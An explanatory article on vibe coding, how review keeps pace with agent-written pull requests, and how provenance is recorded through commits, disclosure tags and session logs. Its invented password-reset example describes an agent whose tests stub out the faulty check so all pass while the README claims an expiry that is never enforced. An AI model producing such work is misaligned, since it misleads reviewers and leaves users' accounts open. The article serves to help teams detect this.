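# Vibe coding and provenance: checking agent-written code, tests and documentation when reviewers cannot keep up

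## How vibe coding changed what a reviewer can assume

Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI what to build and accepting the result without reading the code closely. It became practical with coding agents, AI systems that can read and edit a project's files, run commands and submit changes. Agents can now produce clean code, passing tests and full documentation faster than anyone can check them, which makes it hard to decide whether to adopt the work. That decision depends partly on provenance, the checkable record of who or what made a change, from which inputs, with which tools and on whose behalf. It also depends on whether the code does its job, whether anybody has run it, and what it can access once it is in use.

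### How a change enters a software project

Programmers keep the text files that make up a program in a repository, a folder that also preserves earlier versions. Each commit in that history records a batch of edits, with a date, an author's name and a short message about their purpose. Most repositories also contain a README, the document a newcomer opens first, which describes what the software does and how to use it.

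Normally only a few people can change a project's official copy, and everyone else has to propose changes. On GitHub, a site that hosts a large part of the world's open-source code, a proposal is called a pull request. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes how outside contributors submit proposals and maintainers, who have privileged access, assess them and either merge them into the code or reject them. Companies use the same procedure among colleagues. A pull request consists of a description in ordinary language and a "diff", the list of lines added and removed. A pull request is agent-authored if a coding agent substantially produced its content, whoever submits it.

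A proposed change usually goes through two checks before it is merged, one of which is automatic. Programmers write tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and compare the outcome with the expected one. A continuous integration (CI) service runs these tests on every proposed change. *Continuous integration in a social-coding world* (2015) describes how the service merges an incoming pull request into a separate testing copy, runs the existing tests there and notifies both the contributor and the project's owner of the results. A pass means only that no test failed, so any behaviour the tests don't exercise remains unchecked.

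The other check is code review, in which someone besides the author reads the change, asks questions and approves it or sends it back. The practice goes back to Fagan's 1976 paper on inspections at IBM. Those inspections were done in stages and could take up three percent of a project's total effort. Review today is mostly lighter, and often one colleague reads the diff in a browser between other tasks.

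### The coinage, and how its meaning spread

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025 to describe a way of programming in which one can "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every edit the model proposed, no longer read the diffs, and pasted error messages back in without comment until the errors went away. The code grew beyond his understanding. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and did not recommend it for anything bigger.

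Within weeks, people were applying the term "vibe coding" to any programming with AI help. Simon Willison, a programmer who maintains the open-source data tool Datasette and writes a widely read blog on AI coding, objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025). He argued that if an AI wrote the code but a person then reviewed it, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to somebody else, that was ordinary software development. His own rule for production code (code that real users depend on) was to commit nothing he could not explain.

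"Vibe coding" is still used in both a narrow and a broad sense. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, uses the narrow sense, in which the person never looks at the code, and recommends the technique for disposable software with a limited audience. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha et al. (2026) use the broad sense, in which natural language is the main interface and the amount of human review varies. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, places both on a spectrum from minimal oversight to structured validation. The narrow sense is more useful to someone deciding whether to merge, because it identifies code that nobody has read.

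Willison's own practice then moved along that spectrum. In October 2025 he suspected that knowing when not to read an agent's code closely was becoming a key skill, and found the thought deeply uncomfortable. By May 2026, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, he admitted that "I'm not reviewing every line of code that they write anymore", even for production code. The agents had become so reliable at routine work, such as fetching records from a database and returning them in a standard format, that he had stopped expecting mistakes there. He compared this to using another team's component in a large company without reading its source code. But he conceded that an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose and cannot answer for its work. He also saw in himself the normalization of deviance, in which each skipped precaution that does no harm makes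 the next one easier to skip.

This is only one programmer's testimony, but it is telling because he had publicly drawn the line fourteen months earlier. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, offers an explanation that does not depend on his temperament. An agent's main advantage is speed, and a person who reads all of its output loses most of that advantage. So people who begin by reviewing everything slide towards reviewing little. She believes, though she has not counted, that this is happening to most users of these tools.

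### What tidy work used to show

Reviewers used to look to the work itself for hints of how well a contributor understood the software. Someone who had written forty sensible tests by hand had presumably thought about forty situations the software might meet, which is hard to do without learning how it behaves. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source projects at GitHub, lists clean code, fast turnaround and the handling of complexity among the "old signals" that a person had invested time in understanding a codebase. An agent now produces all of them in seconds. Willison says he can make a repository with a hundred commits, a beautiful README and comprehensive tests in half an hour, and that he cannot tell by looking whether a repository was made that way or with a great deal of care, even when the project is his own.

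Full tests and documentation used to be what signalling theory in economics calls a signal, in this case that the author of a pull request understood it. The strength of evidence for a hypothesis depends on how much more often it appears when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the pull requests whose authors understood them used to arrive with full tests and documentation, compared with 10% of the others. Seeing both then multiplied the odds that the author understood the change by eight. If agents now supply both in 80% of cases regardless of the author's understanding, the multiplier is one, and a reviewer can't infer anything about that understanding from their presence. This is true even if the code has become better on average.

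A similar change has been measured in hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied written applications on an online job platform before and after language models arrived. Before, applicants who spent more effort wrote proposals that scored higher as signals. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, more effort went with a weaker signal, though the average proposal scored higher than the old ones at every level of effort. The comparison with a week of programming is limited, because even before language models, more than three-quarters of the applications with a usable measure of effort had taken under two minutes. Still, reviewers describe the same pattern of documents that look better but reveal less about the person who submitted them.

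Effort had a second use that the signalling argument doesn't cover. Armin Ronacher, a programmer whom Willison quotes, points out that changing a colleague's part of a system used to require reading their code and asking them questions. Much of that effort was waste, but some of it, in his view, was how two people found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked.

The effort of checking has not fallen to match. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published in February 2026 as the number of pull requests was climbing, acknowledges that the effort once needed to contribute never guaranteed quality, but says it "filtered for engagement". Cabunoc Mayes describes a maintainer who spends forty-five minutes on a thoughtful reply to a polished pull request, then gets no answer, or one that shows the contributor cannot explain the change. Saffron, writing from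 the forum software project Discourse, makes the same complaint in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*. He asks contributors to label their work either as a prototype, which nobody vouches for, or as a change that they have read line by line and stand behind. With the label, contributors state some of what reviewers could once infer from how the code looked.

Reviewers already say they trust passing tests less when an AI wrote the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked how likely they were to accept a change that had passed CI, without requesting further explanation. For a refactor, which should leave the code's behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were likely to accept it from a human author and 19.7% from an AI. The true effect of authorship is probably smaller than that gap, since the AI question always came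 second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. One respondent used to glance over added tests but now read them with maximum scrutiny, because generated tests can check nothing of substance and still achieve what looks like perfect coverage (the share of code that the tests run).

### Was human code ever well reviewed?

A sceptic can reply that this account overstates how well review worked before vibe coding. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues this at length, citing two studies. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers hope to catch defects but mostly deliver style corrections, minor improvements and questions, and Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft did not find deep, logical bugs. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), about 75% of review comments in the classic studies concern maintainability (naming, structure, readability)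 rather than functional faults. The paper also cites a shallow-review rate of 14%. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) puts the share of comments about security at roughly 1%.

Even skilled reviewers miss bugs they are looking for. Lemmer-Webber retells an experiment from Ka-Ping Yee's dissertation on voting machines. Yee and David Wagner planted three bugs, which they rated easy, medium and hard, in about 100 lines of a voting program and told a group of experienced reviewers where to look. The reviewers spent about 20 hours in total. One found the easy and medium bugs within about 70 minutes, others needed two to four hours to find the easy one, and nobody found the hard one. Mark Miller, one of the reviewers, later told Lemmer-Webber that all three had seemed obvious once pointed out.

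The objection does defeat one proposed remedy, which is to make a person read every generated line. That would not restore a lost guarantee, because reading never provided one. Willison made a similar point in August 2026, writing that eyeballing every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. The rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, supports him. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic used agents to move it from one programming language to another in a pull request that added over a million lines. He relied on adversarial AI review and on Bun's existing test suite, which had a million assertions and worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. By Sumner's account, hardly anyone noticed when the new version went into use.

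It leaves the larger problem unsolved, however. Review was only one of the protections. A colleague who skimmed a change and approved it was relying, knowingly or not, on an author who had spent days working on the problem. When the author is an agent and the submitter has not read the code, that skim is the only time a person looks at the change. Review was still useful. *Towards Automating Code Review Activities* (2021) summarises several earlier studies, which agree that reviewed code was less likely to introduce bugs than unreviewed code, though careful projects may both review more and write code more carefully. Bun's tests were also independent in a way that tests in most agent-authored pull requests are not, because there the same agent writes the code and the tests in one sitting.

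### A password reset, as an invented example

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer at a small company asks a coding agent to add password reset to a web service with customer accounts. Customers who forget their password should be able to request an emailed link and use it to choose a new one. The agent opens a pull request with 900 changed lines and 40 tests. According to the updated README, reset links expire after 15 minutes, and according to the pull request description, all tests pass.

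Reset links have a time limit because anyone who holds a working link can take over the account, and emails stay for years in inboxes that other people may get into. The agent's code calculates an expiry time for each link and stores it in the database but never compares it with the current time, so a link from last spring still opens the account.

The tests do not reveal this because they replace the link-checking function with a stand-in that accepts any link. Programmers often use stand-ins, for instance to avoid sending real emails during a test, but this one replaces the code that contains the fault. All 40 tests pass and the description reports them accurately, but the README is wrong.

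A plausible-but-wrong patch looks right and passes the available tests but does not do what the developer asked for. Few experienced reviewers would approve one just because it passed CI. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 8.4% of respondents were likely to accept security-sensitive code from a human without more explanation, and 5.4% from an AI. But asking for more explanation takes little effort, and an agent can supply that too. At the pace of Yee's reviewers, 900 lines would take 180 hours to review.

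### Four separate questions

The pull request seems to settle a good deal at once, largely because its evidence runs together questions that have different answers.

The account name on a pull request identifies who submitted the change, but it may not show that an agent wrote the code, what instructions the agent had, or whether the developer read the result. A full record of this would not supply the missing expiry check, but it would show the reviewer which parts people had paid attention to and who can answer for the change. In *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming* (Mims, 2026), product leads at OpenAI and Anthropic both say that this responsibility stays with people, though OpenAI's product lead was speaking specifically about critical systems.

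Code is correct if it meets its requirement, which here is that a link stops working after 15 minutes. The reviewer has to know the requirement from somewhere other than the code, then find the line that enforces it or a test that would fail if that line were missing. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same 239 practitioners, reports that 55.2% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases enough evidence to approve an AI-authored change, compared with 28.5% for a human-authored one.

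The 40 passing tests show that some of the code was run, but the function that checks links was not. Anyone who requested a reset, waited sixteen minutes and clicked the link would have seen the fault. Willison now values a project that somebody has used every day for two weeks more than one with good tests and documentation. But even regular use can miss this fault, because nearly everyone who asks for a reset link clicks it within a minute or two, when the faulty version still works.

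Permission covers what the agent could access while it worked and what the finished code can access once the company deploys it. Password-reset code has to send email and overwrite stored passwords. It doesn't need to read payment records, but it can if the service runs all its code under one database login with access to everything. Adding the missing expiry check would not change that access.

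## Measuring whether review keeps up with agent output

The reviewer of the password-reset pull request would have others to review too. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), an engineer's blog post, reports 170 merged pull requests in the engineer's busiest seven days, or about 24 a day. Of these, 153 were written on the company's own cloud system for coding agents. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of respondents said that more pull requests needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A team needs counts to tell whether its reviewers are keeping up, and these are less straightforward than they look.

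### What to count

Arrivals are the pull requests that authors submit for review each day. Counting them gives a ten-line fix the same weight as the 900-line password reset, so a team also needs to measure the size of the changes, usually as the median number of lines added and removed. Waiting time runs from the request for review to the first human response, and review time runs from that response to approval. Both measure elapsed time, so a review time of two days may include only twenty minutes of reading.

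Automated reviewers distort waiting time unless the team filters them out, because a bot can comment long before any person looks at the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where bots produced about 38% of the review entries, so it counted the first human review or comment as the start of review. LinearB, which sells engineering analytics, also measures the time from first approval to merge in its *2025 Benchmark Report*. If that time is long, the delay comes after review, for instance from slow tests or a release freeze.

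A team can track the share of changes it merges without review, but it first has to decide what counts as a review. He et al. distinguish substantive reviews, which include a comment written by a person, from silent approvals, which do not. LinearB offers a rough measure of review depth called PR maturity, the share of a pull request's final changes that were already there when the author published it. If 20 of the 100 lines in the final version changed after publication, the maturity is 80%. LinearB treats a very high value as a sign of ineffective review, although a good change also passes through review intact.

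Reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) and incidents (failures in the running service) show up later. Software can count reverts, but a person usually has to trace an incident back to the change that caused it.

### A queue with room for twenty reviews a day

Suppose a team can complete 20 reviews in an eight-hour day, an average of 24 minutes each. The simplest queueing model treats the team as a single reviewer who takes pull requests in the order they arrive. It assumes that pull requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than average and a few are much longer. Nobody withdraws a pull request, and none comes back for a second review.

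Under these assumptions, a pull request takes an average of 1/(capacity − arrivals) days from arrival to the end of review. Multiplying this time by the arrival rate gives the average number of pull requests in the system, a relation known as Little's law.

| Arrivals a day | Share of capacity in use | Mean stay | Average number waiting or in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | a quarter of a day | 4 |
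| 18 | 90% | half a day | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | one day | 19 |
| 24 | more than 100% | no stable value | grows by 4 a day |

Increasing arrivals from 16 to 19 a day, a rise of less than a fifth, quadruples the stay because the team has only one spare slot a day, instead of four, to catch up after a busy morning. At 24 arrivals a day, the team never catches up. After 20 working days the backlog is 80 pull requests, which would take four days to clear even if nothing new arrived.

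Larger changes have the same effect as more changes. If the average review grows from 24 minutes to 30, capacity falls from 20 reviews a day to 16. Sixteen new changes a day, which were manageable before, now use all of that capacity, and in this model the queue again has no stable length.

Real teams depart from the assumptions. Agents can submit work in bursts, which lengthens the wait, and every revision that needs another look counts as a new arrival. Most importantly for measurement, people change how they review when the queue is long. A team with 24 arrivals a day can restore the quarter-day stay by reviewing 16 of them and merging the other eight unread, or by cutting the average review to 17 minutes. Either change makes the waiting time look healthy again. A reviewer who spends 24 minutes on the password reset must already read 38 lines a minute, and at 17 minutes the pace is above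 50.

### What happened at companies that adopted agents

The largest study so far is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study compares the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that the firms would have followed similar paths without the tools. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that security reviews, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, plausibly for reasons unrelated to how fast the firm is growing.

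Their November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After a firm adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review took 58.5% longer, and reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change. Resolved issues (tasks a team has finished) rose by only 13.7%, an estimate the economists call borderline.

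In the queue example, an increase of 35.7% would turn 16 arrivals a day into almost 22, more than the team could handle. The firms probably avoided an ever-growing backlog by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. A firm can move only so many people quickly. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews, and Woodruff argues that hiring cannot easily supply such people.

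Two days before his summary, Woodruff had published an essay claiming that most teams rubber-stamp the work when output triples, and that what they ship breaks more. He withdrew both claims after reading in the paper that reviews had become slower and more thorough, and that bug reports per developer had not changed significantly. He still cautioned that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on incidents.

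The figures for finished work are less settled than those for review. In the August 2026 version, which used data to March from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton found that agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, and they ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%. The November estimate of 13.7% is just above that limit. Better agents, five more months of data and a different set of firms could each explain the difference. Jellyfish's account of an earlier version, based on 500 companies, described pull requests moving through the pipeline faster in its own data.

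Review became thinner at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the researchers' more cautious estimate, each developer's own use of AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers cannot tell how much of it was due to AI.

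The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The changes were also larger, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share that received a substantive human review fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

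The percentages understate this shift because the total number of pull requests was also growing. If the shares and the volume refer to the same months, the number of pull requests with a substantive human review rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that such measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

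This company and the average firm in Chen and Stratton's sample seem to have responded differently to the same pressure. A target for merged pull requests may have contributed, because careful review slows progress toward it. Even so, AI-authored changes at the company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. They drew slightly more comments but needed no more rounds of revision.

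Meta reports the same pressure on a larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) found that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for over 80% of that growth. The number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9%. If both increases apply to the same changes, each developer was sending reviewers about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper does not give the size of the drop, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

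Meta's response was RADAR, a system that reviews changes automatically and merges those that pass a series of risk checks. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes when the paper was written. Those changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so a large gap would appear even if its reviews added nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a duration cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that the other changes took over 330% longer.

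### From code to releases

Extra pull requests matter to users only if they lead to released software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. Developers who had adopted everything up to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, opened about 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

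Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one can hardly replace the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, chosen here for illustration, would be:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, so does output. Tripling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 24%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Any further increase has to come from more human effort or from automating the later stages.

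This is consistent with a review bottleneck but doesn't demonstrate one. A release can bundle any number of pull requests, so a project that publishes once a month may improve a great deal without releasing more often. Besides review, the human effort in the model includes deciding what to build and preparing it for users. The study also has little information on quality and omits software that companies use only internally. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months, and reviewers have little influence over how much people use an app.

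### How much human review agent-authored changes get

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Of these pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 15.9% had some visible human participation.

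Agents' work got about as much human attention as human work in the same places. In repositories that had both kinds, people took part in 30.1% of agent-authored pull requests and 30.8% of human-authored ones. The agents' changes were slightly less likely to have no recorded review, at 28.9% against 34.5%. So the 61.4% partly reflects which repositories the agents were working in.

How people took part in review did differ. Among reviewed changes, people reviewed 25.2% of the human-authored ones without any AI reviewer, compared with 8.1% of the agent-authored ones. Instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, made up 25.9% of human comments on agent-authored changes and 1.6% of those on human-authored changes.

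*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports much higher rates of review in 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people. Among "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, when none of the paper's detection methods found any AI-written pull requests, so part of the difference between them and other contributors predates the agents.

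Much of the difference between 80% and 30% probably comes from definitions. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they cannot tell a silent approval from no inspection. On GitHub, a formal review can be an approval with no comment. At the company in He and colleagues' study, 68% of pull requests had a human review by the end if silent approvals count, and 21% if they do not.

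### Why the same records support opposite trends

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem with a different set of public GitHub data. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* uses the full pull-request histories of the repositories in an existing collection of agent activity. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for human-authored pull requests. This suggests that maintainers at first often merged agents' work without human review, then began to treat it like anybody else's. But the paper cites a study which found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents.

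Their results could also show either more or less independent review for agent-authored changes than for human-authored ones, depending on how the developer who invoked the agent is classified. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-authored pull requests, and the corresponding figure for human-authored ones was 21.5%. The developer could count as an independent reviewer, since the agent wrote the code, or as an author checking their own work.

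In an invented example, colleagues review 45 of 100 agent-authored pull requests, only the developer who invoked the agent examines another 40, and nobody looks at the remaining 15. Colleagues review 65 of 100 human-authored pull requests. The agent-authored changes get more review than the human-authored ones (85% against 65%) if the invoking developer counts as a reviewer, but less (45% against 65%) if that developer counts as the author. Both choices are defensible, and a team measuring its own work can avoid choosing by reporting the three groups separately.

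Pull-request data also omit any reading done before the pull request is opened. The developer who requested the password reset might have read the code during the agent's session, noticed that nothing checked the expiry time and told the agent to add the check. The corrected version could then be merged without comments or changes, with a PR maturity of 100%. A pull request that nobody had read would produce the same data. The difference would appear only in the session record (the log of the agent's prompts, actions and tool outputs), which researchers who collect data from GitHub usually don't have.

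When reviews become lighter, agents may not be the cause. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agent activity began. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider shifts in how people develop software. Without that comparison group, the lighter reviews would have looked like an effect of agents. Agents did seem to have one large effect, a 76.8% increase in the length of pull-request descriptions, and to improve testing slightly.

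Reverts and incidents record consequences, but only after somebody notices a fault. If the team merged the faulty password reset, it would appear to work in everyday use. The change would count as reviewed if anyone had approved it, and as successful because nobody had reverted it, until someone used an old link to take over an account. A low revert rate is least informative about faults like this one, where review matters most.

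The rates can also mislead. Many small, safe changes lower the share of changes that are reverted, even if the risky ones are no better than before. Adams and colleagues add that engineers revert some changes as a precaution, repair some failures without declaring an incident, and may blame the wrong change when several go live close together. So a team should look at counts as well as rates, and track changes to sensitive code separately.

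### Is review the bottleneck?

Longer reviews alone don't prove that review is the bottleneck, the step that limits what the whole process can deliver, because an even longer queue may be forming at a later step. Octopus Deploy, which sells tools for releasing software, makes this objection to studies that leave out changes that have not yet reached users. The company has an interest in drawing attention to releases, but the reasoning is sound. If approved changes are already piling up before release, faster review will only make that queue longer.

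Telemetry from another vendor leaves the same uncertainty. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in the newsletter of the CI company CircleCI, draws on more than 22 million automated test and build runs from August 2026. The number of runs on a typical day on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, had risen by 40% since the first quarter. Builds had also become quicker and more reliable, but most teams were not delivering correspondingly faster. The article attributes this to the work of reviewing, validating and integrating changes, but does not separate the three.

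Chen and Stratton answer the objection better than most because they count an issue as resolved only once its code is in use. They can therefore compare the start of the process with its end, and they measure the slowdown in review between the two. Woodruff reports that in their simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The simulation assumes that review is the constraint, so these figures estimate how much is at stake if that assumption is right but are not evidence for it.

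A direct test would be to speed up review at some randomly chosen teams and measure whether they delivered more working software without more failures. None of these studies did that, but they give good reason to believe that agents send reviewers more work and that, at many firms, approval takes longer as a result. They don't show whether review is what limits delivery in general, or whether quality has held up where people read less.

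A single team can find its own constraint more easily by counting, each week, the changes that are waiting for review, approved but not merged, and merged but not released. If only the first count keeps growing, the team needs more review capacity or fewer new changes. If only one of the other counts keeps growing, faster review will not get the password reset to customers any sooner.

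## Establishing where a change came from

Studies of agent-authored pull requests can count only those in which an agent left a recognisable trace, and someone reviewing a single pull request depends on the same traces. The TODO Group, an association of company offices that manage open-source software, lists questions that an auditor, a customer or a security team might ask months after a merge. These include whether a person or an AI wrote the code, which tools and instructions were involved, who approved the result, and whether anyone can verify the answers independently. Git records who committed a change and CI records which checks passed, but these records don't answer most of the questions.

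Up to five kinds of record may accompany a change. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Record | Who writes it | Who could omit or alter it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git author field | Git, from the settings of the machine in use | Whoever makes or rewrites the commit | Whose name is on the commit? |
| Disclosure tag | The contributor or the agent | The contributor, or a maintainer who edits the message | Did anyone acknowledge using AI? |
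| Line-level record | The coding tool, or the developer in comments | The developer, or another tool that fails to update it | Which lines came from an AI? |
| Saved session record | The coding tool, or software that monitors it | Anyone who can switch off recording or write to the store | What did the developer ask for, and what did the agent do? |
| Signed attestation | A person or service with a signing key | The signer can leave things out or misstate them; others can delete it but cannot change it unnoticed | Who vouches for this account of the change, and is it intact? |

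### The Git author field

Git copies the author's name and email address from the machine's settings without checking them, so anyone can commit under any name. An agent working in a developer's terminal will usually commit under the developer's name, without anyone intending to deceive.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models generated all 2,778 commits, yet 1,990 of them (72%) looked like human work in the Git history. Of the rest, 464 came from accounts named after agents, and 324 carried a person's name but credited an agent in the message. Early in the project, the agents inherited the Git identity of the machines they ran on, and the team set up separate accounts only later. Few repositories allow this comparison between recorded and actual authorship, because it requires knowing where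 every commit came from.

Searching for agents' own accounts finds few of their commits elsewhere too. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. In the data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by the coding agent Claude Code, but only 3.3% of these had the agent's account as author. Most of the others named the agent in the commit message. In an earlier snapshot, they found configuration files for another tool, Cursor, in 28,909 projects, but no commits they could attribute to it. A configuration file shows that somebody set up an agent for the project, but not which changes the agent made.

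Git can also sign a commit with a cryptographic key, which makes the author's name harder to forge. But an agent running on the developer's machine can often use the developer's key too, which limits this protection.

### Disclosure in the commit message

A contributor can disclose AI use in a tag, a line at the end of the commit message in a fixed, searchable format. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidelines ask for "Assisted-by: LLM", followed by the names of any specialised analysis tools. They forbid agents to add the older "Signed-off-by" tag, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code. That person must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

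Until the summer of 2026, the kernel's tag had to name the agent and the model version. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons in the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. Developers could find the commits made with a particular model if a court ruling on copyright went against it, or if it proved prone to a certain type of security flaw. He would not guess whether either use would ever matter. Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, objected that the names gave AI companies free advertising, and his patch removed them.

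Corbet also counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He described the disclosure rule as widely ignored and wanted the project either to enforce it or to drop it. Even when a contributor adds the tag, it may be removed later. When Corbet posted Brauner's change, he noted that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that tags can also disappear when a project squashes a pull request, combining its commits into one.

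Projects' rules on disclosing AI use differ in purpose and strictness. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, has an *AI Tool Use Policy* that asks contributors to label work containing substantial amounts of generated content. The stated purpose is to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM are generated. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), the design program FreeCAD requests disclosure in both the pull request and the commit message, while the Python project appreciates disclosure but does not require it.

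A yes-or-no tag could mean anything from one suggested name to all 900 lines of the password reset. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the picoclaw project, which asks contributors to label their work as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, showed that an agent can easily learn to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". A reviewer who saw "tests" in the password reset's tag would know that the code and the evidence for it had the same source.

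Disclosure is rare in most places researchers have looked. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched 19 scientific projects and found a disclosure on 0.43% of pull requests from 2026 in the median quantum-computing project and on 4.56% in the median comparison project. All eight comparison projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do. A single contributor can also distort these rates. In one project, 1,145 commits, half of the year's total, carried a disclosure, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of them.

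Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025) surveyed 111 developers for *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, and 76.6% said they always or sometimes declare generated code in comments, though "sometimes" could mean rarely. Common reasons for not declaring it were that the developer had rewritten the code extensively or saw using AI as no different from consulting a forum.

How often developers credit AI also depends on the tool. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits, nearly all of which mentioned an AI tool, and found that 30% clearly credited AI with writing code. The share was about 80% among Claude users and 9% among GitHub Copilot users. The paper attributes this to a difference in tool cultures, but default settings probably explain part of it. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution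 with any text, that Cursor lets them turn it off, and that one popular editor changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A jump in disclosed AI use may therefore reflect only a software update.

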